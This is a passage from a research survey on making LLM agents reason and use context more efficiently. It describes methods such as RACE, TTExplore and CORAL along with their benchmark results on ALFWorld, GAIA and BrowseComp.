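A correct attempt always receives a higher reward than an incorrect one, so the agent can't gain reward by using fewer tokens if that makes its answer wrong. The method cut generated tokens by up to 43.6% on search and 84.6% on tool use, with comparable or better accuracy. In the tool-use tests, however, the model writes all its calls in a single reply, and the benchmark compares them with reference calls. The 84.6% reduction is therefore weak evidence about agents that have to respond to new observations.

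*Agent-Omit* (2026) also combines imitation with reinforcement learning, but trains the agent to leave out old observations as well as thoughts. Omitting observations could save more money than omitting thoughts, since agents usually read far more tokens than they generate.

### Adding deep thought to direct exploration

RACE starts with an agent that reasons before every action and removes whatever reasoning it can. TTExplore, from *Test-Time Deep Thinking to Explore Implicit Rules* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), starts with an agent that thinks only briefly and adds longer thoughts at intervals. It is for environments with rules that no observation states. In ALFWorld, for example, an agent can't hold two objects at once, but if it tries, the game may reply only that nothing happened. One such reply reveals little, but several together may be enough to infer the rule. An agent that doesn't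 infer it can repeat the same useless action until it runs out of steps.

TTExplore uses two models, an actor and a thinker. The actor takes the steps, and after every six steps the thinker reads the whole history. The thinker then summarizes the progress, proposes a hidden rule that would explain recent failures, and writes a new plan for the actor.

Chen and colleagues train the thinker in a way that avoids RACE's main limitation. They let a weak model act for a while, so that the history may contain mistakes, and then sample several thoughts from the same point. After each thought, the actor continues on its own for a limited number of steps. The thought earns a reward of 1 if the task score improves and 0 if it doesn't, so the reward depends on the new actions the thought leads to. Each training attempt contains only one sampled thought, which keeps credit assignment simple. Training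 collapsed when attempts contained more than six thoughts.

The trained thinker raised the average score across five text-based environments when paired with either of two small 2024 models as the actor, from 40.9 to 54.3 out of 100 with Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.8 to 46.7 with Llama 3 8B. For a Qwen actor already trained on two of the environments, the average rose only from 55.7 to 58.0. Most of that gain came from an environment the actor hadn't trained on, where the score rose from 50.6 to 60.3. The thinker infers an environment's rules, so it helps less when the actor has already learned them.

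With the thinker, the Llama actor tried a wider range of actions and repeated itself less. In a separate comparison with the Qwen actor, TTExplore took 1.4 times as long as the plain agent and raised the average score from 38.4 to 55.5. Best-of-n with five attempts scored 66.3 but took five times as long, and it needs an environment where the agent can start again.

Chen and colleagues describe TTExplore's thinker as help for an agent that risks getting stuck, but in the experiments it runs every six steps instead of learning when to think. On average, the best interval was six steps when Llama 3 8B served as its own thinker and three with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B. This fits the instability formula of Paglieri and colleagues, in which frequent planning does less harm when the plans are better. Chen and colleagues leave a learned trigger to future work, and a natural next step would be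 to combine one with TTExplore's reward.

### Allocating memory in long tasks

An earlier thought can support later actions only while it, or its conclusion, is still in the agent's context. *Don't Lose the Thread* (Zhu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent decide when to save notes and when to clear its context. The method, called "cognitive resource self-allocation" (CORAL), allocates space in the context rather than reasoning tokens. One tool lets the agent record its plan and the facts it has verified. Another clears the rest of the history and restarts the agent with only the task and those notes.

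On GAIA, a benchmark of research questions for general assistants, Qwen3-8B answered 19.4% correctly as a plain agent and 42.8% with CORAL's memory tools after imitation and reinforcement learning. The average number of model calls fell from 45.3 to 15.2, and input tokens fell by 87%. But the plain agent had no such training, so some of these gains may come from the training rather than the tools. When Qwen3-8B was only prompted to use the tools, calls fell to 21.8 but accuracy rose by only one point. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model from 2025, gained more from the tools without training, going from 60.2% to 65.0% on GAIA and from 34 to 46 correct answers on 150 BrowseComp questions.

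The trained agent cleared its context only about once every five tasks. It wrote notes about four times per task, and Zhu and colleagues think good notes saved it from searching again for information it had already found. Failed attempts included more than twice as many context resets as successful ones, probably because a struggling agent accumulates more clutter in its context.

Clearing the context also removes the evidence behind the notes. Zhu and colleagues changed some of the recorded facts by hand to see whether the agent would notice. It often did while the original search results were still in its context, but never after a reset. An agent that skips reasoning because it settled a question earlier also risks missing an error once it can no longer check how it reached its answer. Zhu and colleagues propose storing a pointer to the source with each fact, so the agent can look it up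 again.
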